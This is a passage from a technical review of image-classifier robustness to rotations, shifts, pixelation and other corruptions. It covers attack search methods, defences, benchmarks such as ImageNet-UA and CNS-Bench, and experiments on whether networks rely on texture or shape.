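A single random rotation and shift lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by 32 percentage points. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a 200-step gradient search lowered accuracy no more than one random rotation and shift did, although the search had full access to the network and random guessing needs none. Trying ten random rotations and shifts lowered accuracy much more.

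Rotation was more harmful than shifting, with ImageNet accuracy under the grid at 45.0 percent for rotation alone and 60.4 percent for shifts alone. Lost corners do not explain the errors. When Engstrom's group placed each picture on a black canvas large enough to hold all of it and retrained the network on these pictures, ImageNet accuracy under the grid was even lower, at 15.4 percent.

### Why gradients miss the worst rotation

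Engstrom's group plotted the loss for individual images against the angle of rotation and the distance of the shift. The surface had many separate peaks, most of them low, and on MNIST it also had large flat areas where the gradient doesn't show which way the loss increases. The angles that fooled the ImageNet network were scattered, so it could be right at one angle, wrong at the next and right again soon after.

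PGD searches rotations poorly, partly because of how software rotates an image. Rotated pixels rarely land exactly on the grid, so the software blends the four nearest original pixels. The gradient describes the effect of rotation only while those four stay the same. In an image 299 pixels wide, a point at the middle of one side is about 150 pixels from the centre and moves a whole pixel for every 0.4 degrees of rotation. The allowed range of 60 degrees therefore contains about 150 such intervals. The gradient at one angle gives little information about the others, so PGD stops at the nearest local maximum of the loss.

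The loss also has peaks under norm-bounded noise, but an attacker who can change 150,528 values can nearly always find a direction that raises it. An attacker with only three settings quickly runs out of such directions.

A few random guesses work so well because, for a substantial minority of images, a fifth or more of the combinations in the grid fooled the network. When a fifth of them work, ten random tries find at least one 89 percent of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Most images had few fooling combinations, though, and if only one in 775 works, ten tries find it about 1 percent of the time, so the full grid search is needed.

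Even the grid can miss the worst case, because its five positions on ImageNet are 12 pixels apart and much smaller movements can change a classifier's prediction. *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (2017) instead used gradients to search for the smallest transformation that fools the network, but Engstrom's group questioned how close this method comes to the true minimum. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) repeatedly divides the range of settings into smaller parts to find the worst combination overall. The search can stop at any time with upper and lower bounds on the worst loss, and it takes seconds per ImageNet image against a ResNet-50.

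### Training on the worst of ten, and voting

Engstrom's group tried two defences. The first was a lower-compute form of adversarial training. For each training image, they drew ten random rotations and shifts and trained on the one with the highest loss, which made training about six times slower. The second was voting. The network classifies several randomly rotated and shifted copies of the test image and returns the most common label. The table gives accuracy under the full grid.

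| Training | MNIST (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |
| One random rotation and shift per image | 95.8 | 58.9 | 32.9 |
| Worst of ten | 97.3 | 69.2 | 52.8 |
| Worst of ten, with voting | 97.0 | 77.3 | 56.5 |

Training with a wider range of movements, again with voting, raised the MNIST and CIFAR-10 figures to 98.5 and 81.5 percent. On ImageNet, training on random movements barely helped and lowered clean accuracy from 76.0 to 66.0 percent, while training on the worst of ten random movements kept clean accuracy at 76.1 percent. Voting alone was unreliable: it raised the ordinary ImageNet network's figure from 31.4 to 40.2 percent but lowered the MNIST network's from 26.0 to 18.8 percent.

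Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang reached a different conclusion in *Beyond Lp Norms*. They found that training on one random transformation per image worked about as well as training on the worst of ten, with a sixth of the computation. But they tested this on a ten-category subset of ImageNet, and Engstrom's group also found a small gap on MNIST, an easy task with ten categories. Engstrom's results are more relevant for 1,000 categories.

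### Twenty-four transformations

Sehwag's group extended the test to 24 transformations in five categories: geometric, random noise, blur, photometric (brightness and contrast) and weather. They also found that gradient-based attacks had little success, because the loss was bumpy for transformations as different as perspective changes, clouds and superpixelation, which fills each irregular patch of similar colour with a single colour. So they took the worst of 50 random settings instead. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained without augmentation fell from 68.4 percent on clean ImageNet images to an average of 21.4 percent over the 24 attacks.

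By group, the averages were 33.7 percent for photometric changes, 28.8 for blur, 21.0 for geometric changes, 15.7 for weather and 14.6 for noise. The paper lists these figures under its ten-category subset, but they match its overall averages only when assigned as they are here. Blur, which includes superpixelation, was among the milder groups. All these numbers depend on how wide a range each transformation had.

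Robustness barely carried over between groups. Training on one kind of blur raised ImageNet accuracy against other blurs by 8 points on average, but the change was −1 point for geometric attacks, +3 for noise, −6 for photometric changes and 0 for weather. Across all pairs of different groups, the average change was −0.25 points. A network can learn to resist many transformations at once, but it has to be trained on each kind. Training on all 24 transformations, with one chosen at random for each image, raised the overall average to 50.0 percent and clean accuracy to 71.8 percent.

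### Shifts of a single pixel

Much smaller movements can also change the predictions of newer networks. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, moved the crop window on a larger photograph, so that a column of pixels leaves on one side and a new one enters on the other, as when a camera turns slightly. An attacker who could choose among one-pixel shifts changed the predicted label on 13.6 percent of images for ResNet-50, 14.6 percent for OpenCLIP and 6.6 percent for DINOv2. With shifts of up to nine pixels, the figures were 30.2, 34.8 and 15.8 percent. These percentages include every change of label, and some of the changes may correct a wrong answer.

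The paper's headline figure, about 40 percent for a one-pixel shift, comes from a stricter test. Shifman and Weiss used the network's internal representation to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same category, and counted a failure if the shift changed the closest match. A negligible change can reverse the order of two nearly tied pictures, so 40 percent overstates the effect on classification.

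Their remedy needs no retraining. Software scores every smaller crop of the image with a fixed formula, and the model classifies only the top-scoring crop. A shifted image contains nearly all the same crops, so the same one usually scores highest. This cut DINOv2's rate of label changes under one-pixel shifts to 1.2 percent, while accuracy fell from 84.1 to 82.4 percent.

Other recent methods undo the transformation before classifying. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) uses large pretrained models, including CLIP, to pick the most typical-looking of several rotated versions of an image. On ImageNet it beat a model trained specifically to correct rotations by up to 11 points. In *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*, Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) add a check that leaves an image alone unless it looks unusual,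 because trying to correct an upright image can cause errors. Pixelation can't be undone this way because averaging permanently removes detail.

Rotation also remains difficult for models that answer questions about images. The 2026 paper *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* tests whether models can tell if one character is a rotation of another. GPT-5.2 recognised 53 percent of true rotations of Times New Roman characters, and Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 79 percent. The test does not measure how well either model names a rotated object.

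### Few settings or many

In ImageNet-UA the ranking of search methods is reversed. Random search left average accuracy at 74.1 percent, while gradient-based search cut it to 7.2 percent. The paper does not name the network, but the gap is too large for that to change the ranking.

The difference comes mainly from the number of settings. A usable grid over three settings needs 775 combinations, but no grid can cover the Elastic attack, which has two settings for each of 50,176 pixels. Smoothness also matters. In several of the attacks, Kaufmann's group smoothed the settings so that neighbouring pixels change together.

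Whether an attacker can try every possible pixelation of an image depends on how many choices the attacker controls. If the attacker chooses only a block size of 2, 3 or 4 pixels and the position of the grid, there are 4 + 9 + 16 = 29 possible images, and the attacker can try them all. If each of 196 blocks has its own level, even five levels per block give about 10¹³⁷ combinations, and the attacker needs gradients. A thorough pixelation test would try every block size and grid position and optimise the levels within each.

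### The UA2 score

Kaufmann's group summarise ImageNet-UA in one number, unforeseen adversarial accuracy (UA2). For a classifier *f*,

$$\mathrm{UA2}(f) = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{A}\text{accuracy of } f \text{ under attack } A \text{ at strength } \varepsilon_A$$

The eight attacks are JPEG, Elastic, Wood (a pattern of concentric rings), Glitch, Kaleidoscope, Pixel, Snow and Gabor (a patterned noise). Each has a low, medium and high strength, and UA2 refers to medium strength unless otherwise labeled.

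The score is easy to reproduce, since five runs on the same network varied by only about 0.1 points, but its meaning depends on arbitrary choices about which attacks to include. Half of the eight included attacks cover the image with something, and only Pixel clearly coarsens it. The other eleven attacks, including Blur, Texture and Fog, are left out of the score. The two highest scores in the paper's main table are 27.7 percent for DINOv2 and 25.8 percent for a vision transformer trained on norm-bounded noise. Without Kaleidoscope, they would be 25.1 and 28.3 percent, and the order would reverse.

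The strengths of these attacks are not comparable. Randomly chosen polygons cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.2 to 6.3 percent before any optimisation, while random changes in the JPEG attack left it at 74.3 percent. Each budget has its own unit, so there is no natural way to equate a Snow budget of 15 with a Pixel budget of 5.

An average also hides the worst case. ConvNeXt-V2-large has a UA2 of 19.2 percent, yet the JPEG attack alone reduces its accuracy to zero. An attacker who can pick from the eight would always use that one. If an image counts as correct only when the classifier survives every attack, accuracy can be no higher than the lowest of the eight scores:

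$$\text{accuracy against the attacker's choice} \;\le\; \min_A \,\text{accuracy under } A$$

UA2 is more useful as a rough measure of how broadly a network resists unfamiliar changes. The separate Pixel score is more informative about coarsening.

### Transformations combined with noise

An attacker can also rotate an image and then add norm-bounded noise. Engstrom's group found that the accuracy losses from the two attacks roughly add up. Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) studied the combination in more detail on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*. They picked the worst rotation and shift from a grid and then ran PGD on the result. In the CIFAR-10 table, "either" means the attacker uses whichever single attack works, and "both" means the attacker applies one on top of the other.

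| Trained to resist | Noise (%) | Rotation and shift (%) | Either (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 56.6 | 18.5 | 11.2 | 4.5 |
| Rotation and shift only | 0.0 | 82.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Whichever is worse | 54.8 | 77.4 | 53.7 | 20.4 |
| Noise, movement and both, in random alternation | 54.0 | 76.0 | 53.5 | 40.2 |

The third network loses more accuracy under noise and movement together than the sum of its separate losses. Its clean accuracy is 84.7 percent. Noise lowers this by 30 points and movement by 7, so adding the losses would give about 47 percent under both, but the measured accuracy is 20 percent. The network had learned to resist noise on upright pictures and movement on noiseless ones. Training that included the combination doubled its accuracy on it. All the accuracies under both are upper limits, because the rotation that does the most damage alone may not be the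 most damaging one once noise is added. A stronger noise attack lowered the best network's accuracy from 40.2 to 35.3 percent.

Rowe's group also proved that, in an artificial problem, no linear classifier can do better than guessing against noise and movement combined. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. In this problem, one input value is a reliable clue to the label, and each of many others is a very weak clue. Together, the weak clues let a linear classifier reach over 99 percent accuracy. Noise can reverse all the weak clues, and movement can put the reliable clue in any of many positions. To use the reliable clue wherever it lands, the classifier must put weight on all those positions, but then the reversed weak clues there push it toward the wrong label.

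With pixelation, the order of the two steps matters more. Noise added after pixelation reaches the classifier at full strength. Pixelating a noisy image averages the noise within each block, which cancels part of it, so a test that adds noise first may make the combination look weaker than it is.

### Tests made with image generators

Formulas for snow or fog look artificial, so some newer tests use image generators. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) uses small add-ons to the generator Stable Diffusion, trained to make a picture gradually snowier, foggier or more like a painting or cartoon. A scale *s* multiplies the add-on's effect, so it serves as a budget. The add-on stays off during the early steps of generation, which fix the layout, so that the object keeps its shape. The benchmark has 14 such changes, 100 ImageNet categories and about 192,000 images.

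A strong setting can turn the object into something else, so Dünkel and colleagues filter the images automatically. On hand-labelled examples, their filter removed 88 percent of the images that no longer showed the right category and wrongly removed 12 percent of the good ones. In a user study of the filtered set, 1 percent of images showed the wrong category. An earlier filter based on CLIP removed 90 percent of the bad images but also 36 percent of the good ones. Many of those good images were hard to classify, so discarding them made classifiers look more robust than they were.

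The ranking of more than 40 classifiers depended on the type and strength of the image change. When images were given a painting style, a standard vision transformer lost less accuracy than the classifiers it was compared with if the style was mild, but more if it was strong. Dünkel et al. therefore recommend reporting accuracy at each strength instead of one average, and the same advice applies to UA2. They also record each image's failure point, the smallest *s* at which the classifier mislabels it. Snow caused failures gradually, while cartoon style caused many at about *s* = 1.5, perhaps because "comic book" is itself an ImageNet category. If so, the classifier's answer may be reasonable and the problem may be the label.

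Unlike CNS-Bench, *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) creates images to fool a particular classifier. It generates a new picture from a prompt that names both the true category and a wrong one, and uses the classifier's gradient to push the picture towards the wrong one. There is no original photograph, and so no distance to limit. Images built against a ResNet-50 fooled it 99.3 percent of the time. Across nine classifiers, including the ResNet-50, they succeeded 68.2 percent of the time on average, compared with 17.6 percent for PGD noise. Two adversarially trained networks failed on 65.3 and 66.8 percent of the generated images.

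Some of that success may be ordinary error on generated pictures rather than an effect of the attack. Dünkel's group found that a ResNet-50 misclassified 32 percent of Stable Diffusion pictures with no attack applied, though Collins's group used an older version of the generator, so the rate may differ. Collins's group also tested an earlier guided method, again choosing wrong categories close in meaning to the true one. It fooled the eight other networks 30 to 44 percent of the time, so ordinary error may account for much of its success. NatADiff fooled the same networks 45 to 72 percent of the time, so ordinary error can account for less of its success.

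The labels are also uncertain. Collins's group evaluate the images with the Inception Score and FID, which measure the quality and realism of whole sets of images, not what each image shows. They acknowledge that visible flaws inflated the success rate of one variant. Because the prompt names two categories, an image of a burger may also contain a banana, and a classifier that answers "banana" may not be wrong.

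## Experiments on why detail-dependent classifiers fail

Accuracy on coarse images can fall for at least four reasons, and several can apply to the same photograph. Each predicts a different experimental result.

| Explanation | What goes wrong | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost detail | The image no longer contains what separates the categories | A network trained on coarse images does no better on them than one trained on sharp images |
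| Texture dependence | The shape survives, but the classifier's answer depends on fine texture | Removing texture costs more accuracy than an equally damaging change to shape |
| Block edges | The classifier treats the edges of the squares as features of the object | Smoothing the edges at the same resolution restores accuracy |
| Unfamiliar input to the early layers | The first layers produce signals that the later layers never received in training | Correcting the early signals restores accuracy while the model's own weights stay fixed |

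Training a new network on coarse images separates lost detail from the other three explanations. The new network can learn to use shape, ignore block edges and process coarse input in its early layers, but it cannot recover information missing from the images. Any accuracy it gains over the original network must come from information in the coarse images that the original did not use.

### Retraining on birds and cars

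The cleanest version of this test needs three numbers: the accuracy *a* of a network trained and tested on sharp images, the accuracy *b* of that network on coarse images, and the accuracy *c* of a network trained and tested on coarse images. Retraining then recovers this share of the fall:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{c-b}{a-b}$$

Two papers from 2016 report all three numbers for categories that differ in fine detail. *Adapting Models to Signal Degradation using Distillation* shrank photographs of birds and cars to 50 × 50 pixels, then enlarged them to 224 × 224. *Fine-to-coarse Knowledge Transfer For Low-Res Image Classification* ran a similar test with AlexNet on the Stanford Cars photographs, which cover 196 kinds of car.

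| Test | Trained and tested on sharp (%) | Trained on sharp, tested on coarse (%) | Trained and tested on coarse (%) | Share recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 50 pixels | 67.0 | 39.4 | 61.0 | 78 |
| Cars, 50 pixels | 59.3 | 7.6 | 41.6 | 66 |
| Cars, AlexNet | 80 | 1.7 | 50.4 | 62 |

AlexNet's 1.7 percent is close to the 0.5 percent expected from guessing, although the coarse pictures still held enough information to identify about half of the cars. Most of the fall in all three tests therefore comes from distribution shift, a difference between a network's training images and the images it has to classify. The rest is an estimate of the effect of lost detail, which is larger for cars. *Adapting Models to Signal Degradation using Distillation* suggests that cars differ in small features such as brand logos and headlights, while colour, which survives shrinking, helps to tell birds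 apart.

These shares are probably too low, because better training recovers more from the same coarse images. In distillation, a network that receives coarse images also learns to reproduce the outputs of a network that receives the sharp versions. Distillation raised accuracy to 64.4 percent on coarse bird images and 48.8 percent on coarse car images, which increases the shares recovered to 91 and 80 percent. Training AlexNet first on sharp car images and then on coarse ones raised its accuracy from 50.4 to 59.5 percent.

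AlexNet also failed when it was trained on coarse images of cars and tested on sharp ones, classifying only 13.3 percent correctly. Lost detail cannot explain this, because a sharp photograph contains all the information in its coarse version. Shrinking the sharp photographs first would have restored the network's accuracy to about 50 percent.

### ImageNet at 16, 32 and 64 pixels

Classifying birds or cars is a narrow task. In *A Downsampled Variant of ImageNet as an Alternative to the CIFAR datasets*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) shrank every image in ImageNet, kept all 1,000 categories, and trained networks directly on the small images. They used Wide ResNets, which have more filters per layer than ordinary ResNets. The table shows the largest network they trained at each image size.

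| Pixels per side | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy (%) | Correct label among top five guesses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8.9 | 40.1 | 64.9 |
| 32 | 37.1 | 59.0 | 81.1 |
| 64 | 37.6 | 67.7 | 87.4 |

A standard ResNet-50 reaches 76.1 percent accuracy on full-size images, so training at 64 pixels lowers accuracy by about 8 points while discarding more than nine-tenths of the pixels. The result at 32 pixels holds for more than one design, since *Collegial Ensembles* (2020) reached 59.4 percent at that size with a different network of 14.8 million parameters.

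These accuracies are lower bounds on what the small images allow. At 32 pixels, accuracy rose from 32.0 percent with a network of 0.44 million parameters to 59.0 percent with one of 37.1 million, and a still larger network might do better. The loss of accuracy also varied by category. With a mid-sized network at 32 pixels, the correct label was among the top five predictions for every trolleybus but for only 26 percent of plastic bags.

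The pixelated photographs in ImageNet-C allow a rough comparison with a standard network, ResNet-50, which made 77 percent as many mistakes on them as AlexNet. AlexNet misclassifies 43.5 percent even of clean images, so ResNet-50's average accuracy on the pixelated ones is probably at most about 66.5 percent. The network trained at 64 pixels scored slightly higher, at 67.7 percent, even though four of the five severity levels in ImageNet-C keep more than 64 pixels a side.

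The two networks differ in strength, however. ResNet-50 has 25.6 million parameters. At 64 pixels, Chrabaszcz and colleagues got 60.5 percent accuracy with 6.2 million parameters and 67.7 percent with 37.6 million, so a network of ResNet-50's size would probably score between the two. They also squeezed each whole photograph into a square, while ImageNet-C crops it. The comparison therefore suggests a gap due to distribution shift on ImageNet but does not measure its size. The matched tests on birds and cars do measure the size of such a gap.

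The zero-shot results in LR0.FM are consistent with this. The mid-sized EVA-CLIP model averaged 28.1 percent at 16 pixels over the 15 datasets, while a much smaller network trained on 16-pixel images reached 40.1 percent on ImageNet. The datasets differ and EVA-CLIP was not trained on the categories, so the 12-point difference does not measure distribution shift either.

### Faces, simple shapes and tissue

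Pixelation is a common way to hide faces, licence plates and text, as *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (2016) notes, but it can leave enough information to identify someone even when that information looks lost. *Robustness Analysis of Face Obscuration* (2019) describes earlier research in which a simple neural network identified people from highly pixelated and blurred faces.

Li and Jiao redrew photographs as simple shapes and trained a new network for each number of shapes. For small photographs in ten categories, accuracy was 60.0 percent with 10 shapes, 67.0 percent with 30, 68.5 percent with 50 and 70.2 percent with 100, compared with 72.1 percent for the originals. For larger photographs in 100 categories, accuracy was much lower than for the originals with 10 or 30 shapes, but nearly as high with 500 to 1,000. More categories thus seem to require more detail, although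 the image sizes and networks also differed.

Losing detail in medical images can reduce accuracy even when classifiers are retrained on the coarser images. In *Anatomy of a Failure*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-50s to find tumours in small square images of prostate tissue. They averaged the pixels in blocks, enlarged the result to the original size and trained a new network at each block size, up to 256 pixels, where each image is a single colour. On tissue stained with the usual dyes, test accuracy started at 83.9 percent and fell steadily as the blocks grew, by more than 20 percent in total. Distribution shift cannot explain this fall, because each network's training and test images had the same block size.

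In the same experiment on infrared images of the tissue, accuracy started at 76.4 percent and changed by less than half a percent, even when each image was reduced to a single average. The infrared images did contain useful detail, but the classifiers trained directly on them had not learned to use it. When Oh and colleagues used a neural network to convert the infrared images into imitations of stained tissue, a classifier trained on the imitations scored 83.2 percent. Stable accuracy after retraining on coarser images therefore does not prove that coarsening removed no useful detail.

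### The claim that networks prefer texture

In 2019 Robert Geirhos, Patricia Rubisch and colleagues reported that networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture. They put the texture of one object onto the shape of another, such as elephant skin on the outline of a cat. People usually named the shape, while convolutional networks, the family that includes ResNets, more often named the texture. Coarsening removes fine texture before it removes broad shape, so this bias would explain why networks fail on coarse images that people can still name.

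In *Informative Dropout for Robust Representation Learning*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried to remove this bias through training. Texture repeats from one patch to the next, while outlines and corners stand out from their surroundings, so they randomly switched off parts of the network during training, most often those that responded to repetitive patches. They reported better robustness to corrupted images, norm-bounded attacks and changes in image style. This fits the texture explanation, but switching off parts of a network at random can also help in other ways.

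Later work questioned the 2019 test itself. It used 1,280 hybrid images in 16 categories, made from 160 pictures that supplied shapes and 48 that supplied textures. Its score counts the answers that match the shape, *n*ₛ, and those that match the texture, *n*ₜ:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

This ratio ignores answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network that names 8 percent of shapes and 2 percent of textures gets the same score as one that names 80 and 20 percent. When they let standard convolutional networks choose from all 1,000 ImageNet labels, the networks named the shape 4 percent of the time and the texture 21 percent, so the ratio describes only about a quarter of the answers. The original test misses this because it considers only its own categories,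 so a network whose first choice was "rabbit" can still get credit for "cat".

The hybrids were also hard for people. Kim and colleagues asked 88 participants to name shapes and textures and measured how well they agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes and only 0.29 for textures, but rose to 0.98 and 0.80 with new pictures that show a shape alone or a texture alone. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the hybrids and 0.49, or almost no preference, on the new pictures. The new figure depends on the choice of categories, because the shapes come from objects such as clocks and the textures from others such as strawberries, and no picture makes the network choose between a shape and a texture.

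The software's definition of texture is another problem. Style transfer, the technique behind the hybrids, usually describes texture by a table that records which of a network's features occur together, whatever their position in the image. This table is called a Gram matrix. With *F*ᵢₘ for the strength of feature *i* at position *m*, its entries are

$$G_{ij} = \sum_m F_{im}F_{jm}$$

de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, computed these matrices with 12 networks for 5,640 photographs of textures, which people had sorted into 47 kinds such as striped or bumpy. Software then grouped the photographs by their matrices. The best grouping captured about 2.7 bits of information about the human categories, out of a possible 5.5. So what style transfer copies as texture only partly matches what people mean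 by the word, though a different way of grouping the photographs might have captured more.

### Removing one feature at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed one kind of information from ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy fell, instead of using images with conflicting cues as the 2019 test did. They had three objections to that test: the painted textures also carried colour and pieces of outline, the textures covered the background as well as the object, and the human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

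They used 800 photographs in 16 broad categories and four alterations:

- To disrupt global shape, they cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the squares.
- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid.
- To reduce texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but largely preserves strong edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the picture to grey.

Twenty people each saw only one version of each photograph, for a fifth of a second, then chose a category by name. The table shows what percentage of their original accuracy the people and some of the 12 networks kept.

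| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed | Accuracy on originals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 | 96.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 | 95.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 | 93.1 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 | 85.6 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 | 92.9 |
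| CLIP transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 | 93.6 |

With basic training, ResNet-50 kept four-fifths of its accuracy when the filter reduced texture but barely a quarter when shuffling disrupted local shape. With modern training, the same design kept 61.8 percent after shuffling. Burgert and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape and have no built-in bias towards texture. Networks trained on aerial and satellite images lost much more accuracy when the filter reduced texture than networks trained on everyday photographs did.

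The human sample is small. If each person saw all 800 photographs, four people judged each altered version. That is enough to show that people handle shuffled squares better than a basic ResNet-50 does, but too few for fine distinctions. The choice of photographs also favoured the networks, because most were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with the greatest confidence.

A more serious problem is that the alterations differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues compared image properties before and after each change and found that the bilateral filter left 52 percent of the texture, while shuffling with a 6 × 6 grid left 18 percent of the shape. A network could lose more accuracy from shuffling simply because shuffling removes more of the property it targets.

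### Matching the damage

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put both kinds of damage on one scale. They described each image by a fixed set of wavelet measurements, which record patterns at several sizes, and found the 15 combinations of these that best separate the 16 categories in clean images. Let *J* be the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. Their damage index is

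$$\mathrm{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

An index of 0 means the categories are as far apart as they were before the image was transformed. Jiang and colleagues reduced texture with Gaussian blur and distorted shape with a smooth warp, each at many strengths, and compared accuracy at similar values of the index. All five convolutional networks they tested kept less of their accuracy under blur than under warping, which reverses the 2025 conclusion. At one pair of settings that were not matched for damage, ResNet-50 kept 64.1 percent of its accuracy under blur and 72.3 percent under warping, while five transformers kept an average of 83.6 percent under blur and 84.2 percent under warping.

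The reversal is less decisive because Jiang and colleagues changed which alterations they used as well as matching them. Gaussian blur weakens edges more than the bilateral filter does, and a warp keeps neighbouring parts of an object together while shuffling separates them. They also fitted the 15 combinations for their index to the same 800 clean images that serve as the reference, using up to 512 numbers per image. With so few images, the fit can separate the categories partly by chance, and then almost any change to the images raises the index, whether or not it removes information about the category.

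Conflict and suppression tests can disagree even when both work as intended, because a conflict test measures which evidence is stronger and a suppression test measures whether the remaining evidence is enough. Suppose a network adds up evidence for each category, and a photograph of a cat gives "cat" 3 points for its shape and 4 for its texture, while the strongest wrong category has 2 points. In a hybrid of cat shape and elephant texture, "elephant" wins by 4 to 3, so the network appears to prefer texture. If the texture is removed from the original photograph, "cat" still wins by 3 to 2, so the network does not need texture to classify the photograph correctly. If the strongest wrong category had 3.5 points instead, removing the texture would cause an error, but removing the shape would not.

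For coarsening, the size of the features may matter more than whether they are texture or shape. Burgert and colleagues also tested an 11-pixel box blur, which averages neighbouring pixels as pixelation does. It left 19 percent of the texture and 36 percent of the shape, because fine outlines disappear along with fine surface detail. Both sides of the dispute can therefore be right that a network depends on small features, whether they call those features texture or shape. Dependence on only the very finest detail would not explain the failures, since removing the highest frequencies from whole photographs lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by only 13.5 points in the AdvDrop experiments.

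### Block edges and invented detail

Networks fail even without the sharp edges that pixelation adds, which a network might mistake for parts of the object. Pathak and colleagues enlarged their images smoothly, without adding such edges, and the EVA-CLIP model still lost more than half of its accuracy at 16 pixels. *RAIN* (2020), which studies random resizing as a defence against attacks, also found that accuracy on clean images dropped severely after bicubic shrinking and enlarging, and traced the drop to missing high frequencies.

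Block edges might still add to the damage. Shuffling the squares of an image, as Burgert and colleagues did, also creates false edges. A 3 × 3 grid creates four such lines, and the ResNet-50 with basic training kept 83 percent of its accuracy even though the squares were also out of place. So a few false edges do limited harm, but pixelating a 224-pixel image into 4-pixel blocks creates 110 lines. In the *Tempora* results, pixelated images were easier to classify than blurred ones, which is evidence against a large extra effect, but the two corruptions remove different amounts of detail at the same severity.

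A direct test of how much block edges affect accuracy would shrink each photograph once, then enlarge the small image in two ways, by copying each pixel into a square and by smooth interpolation. Both versions would contain the same information about the object, so any difference in accuracy would come from the enlarging method. ImageNet-C and LR0.FM each use only one method, so the size of the effect remains unknown.

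If missing high frequencies were the whole problem, putting some back should help. *RAIN* does this with a super-resolution network, which enlarges an image and fills in plausible fine detail. At very low resolution the method backfires. Pathak and colleagues applied five super-resolution systems before the EVA-CLIP model, and all of them lowered its accuracy:

| Enlargement method | Accuracy at 16 pixels (%) | Accuracy at 32 pixels (%) |
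|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bicubic | 25.0 | 51.2 |
| Inf-DiT | 20.9 | 48.0 |
| AddSR | 15.0 | 35.2 |
| SwinIR | 12.7 | 34.3 |
| ESRGAN | 10.0 | 28.9 |
| BSRGAN | 8.8 | 26.9 |

The systems had not learned to restore these kinds of images, and they failed to reconstruct the pictures at 16 pixels. Adding sharp detail that belonged to the wrong object was worse than adding no detail.

### Unfamiliar input to the early layers

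Neural networks process images in layers, and the early ones respond to small local patterns. Pathak and colleagues compared each layer's internal signals in the mid-sized EVA-CLIP model at low resolution with those at 224 pixels. The early layers differed most and the late layers least, and the difference shrank as resolution rose. This is consistent with coarse images mainly disturbing the first steps of processing. However, the comparison measures only the distance between signals, and a small difference in a late layer can change the model's answer more than a large one in an early layer.

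They then tried to repair the early signals without changing the model's weights. A vision transformer turns each square patch of an image into a list of numbers, called a token, and passes the tokens through a series of blocks. The repair, LR-TK0, adds a trained correction to every token just before each block and once more after the last. It works as follows:

1. Take 7,000 random image captions and use an image generator to make 30 pictures from each.
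2. Shrink each picture to random sizes between 16 and 128 pixels.
3. Give the sharp picture to the original model and record its output.
4. Give the sharp and coarse versions to a copy of the model with the corrections.
5. Adjust only the corrections, so that both outputs of the copy move closer to the original model's output for the same picture.

The training uses no category labels and none of the 15 test datasets. The corrections add 2 million parameters to MetaCLIP and OpenCLIP and 5.5 million to EVA-CLIP. Each model originally has about 150 million. The table gives average accuracy over the 15 datasets, before and after the repair.

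| Model | 16 pixels (%) | 32 pixels (%) | 64 pixels (%) | Full size (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-CLIP | 28.1 → 31.3 | 53.5 → 54.1 | 65.2 → 64.8 | 69.6 → 69.0 |
| MetaCLIP | 23.4 → 30.2 | 47.0 → 51.0 | 62.9 → 62.6 | 69.4 → 67.9 |
| OpenCLIP | 24.8 → 27.4 | 49.8 → 49.9 | 63.6 → 63.4 | 70.4 → 69.8 |

At 16 pixels, the repair recovered only 3.2 of the 41.5 points of accuracy that EVA-CLIP had lost, or 8 percent, and 15 percent of MetaCLIP's loss. Retraining on coarse car images recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy, though the tests differ too much for an exact comparison. Missing detail surely explains some of the loss at 16 pixels, but either unfamiliar early input is a minor part of the problem or this repair cannot fully correct it.

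The results of starting the corrections at different blocks support the layer comparison. At 16 pixels, the unrepaired EVA-CLIP model kept 38.0 percent of its full-size accuracy on average, compared with 42.4 percent with corrections throughout. It kept 41.4 percent when corrections started after block 5, 39.6 percent after block 8, and 38.4 percent after block 11. Early corrections thus helped most, but starting after block 5 still kept about three-quarters of the gain, so correcting later layers can make up for much of the early disturbance. Starting later also means fewer corrections, which may explain part of the decline.

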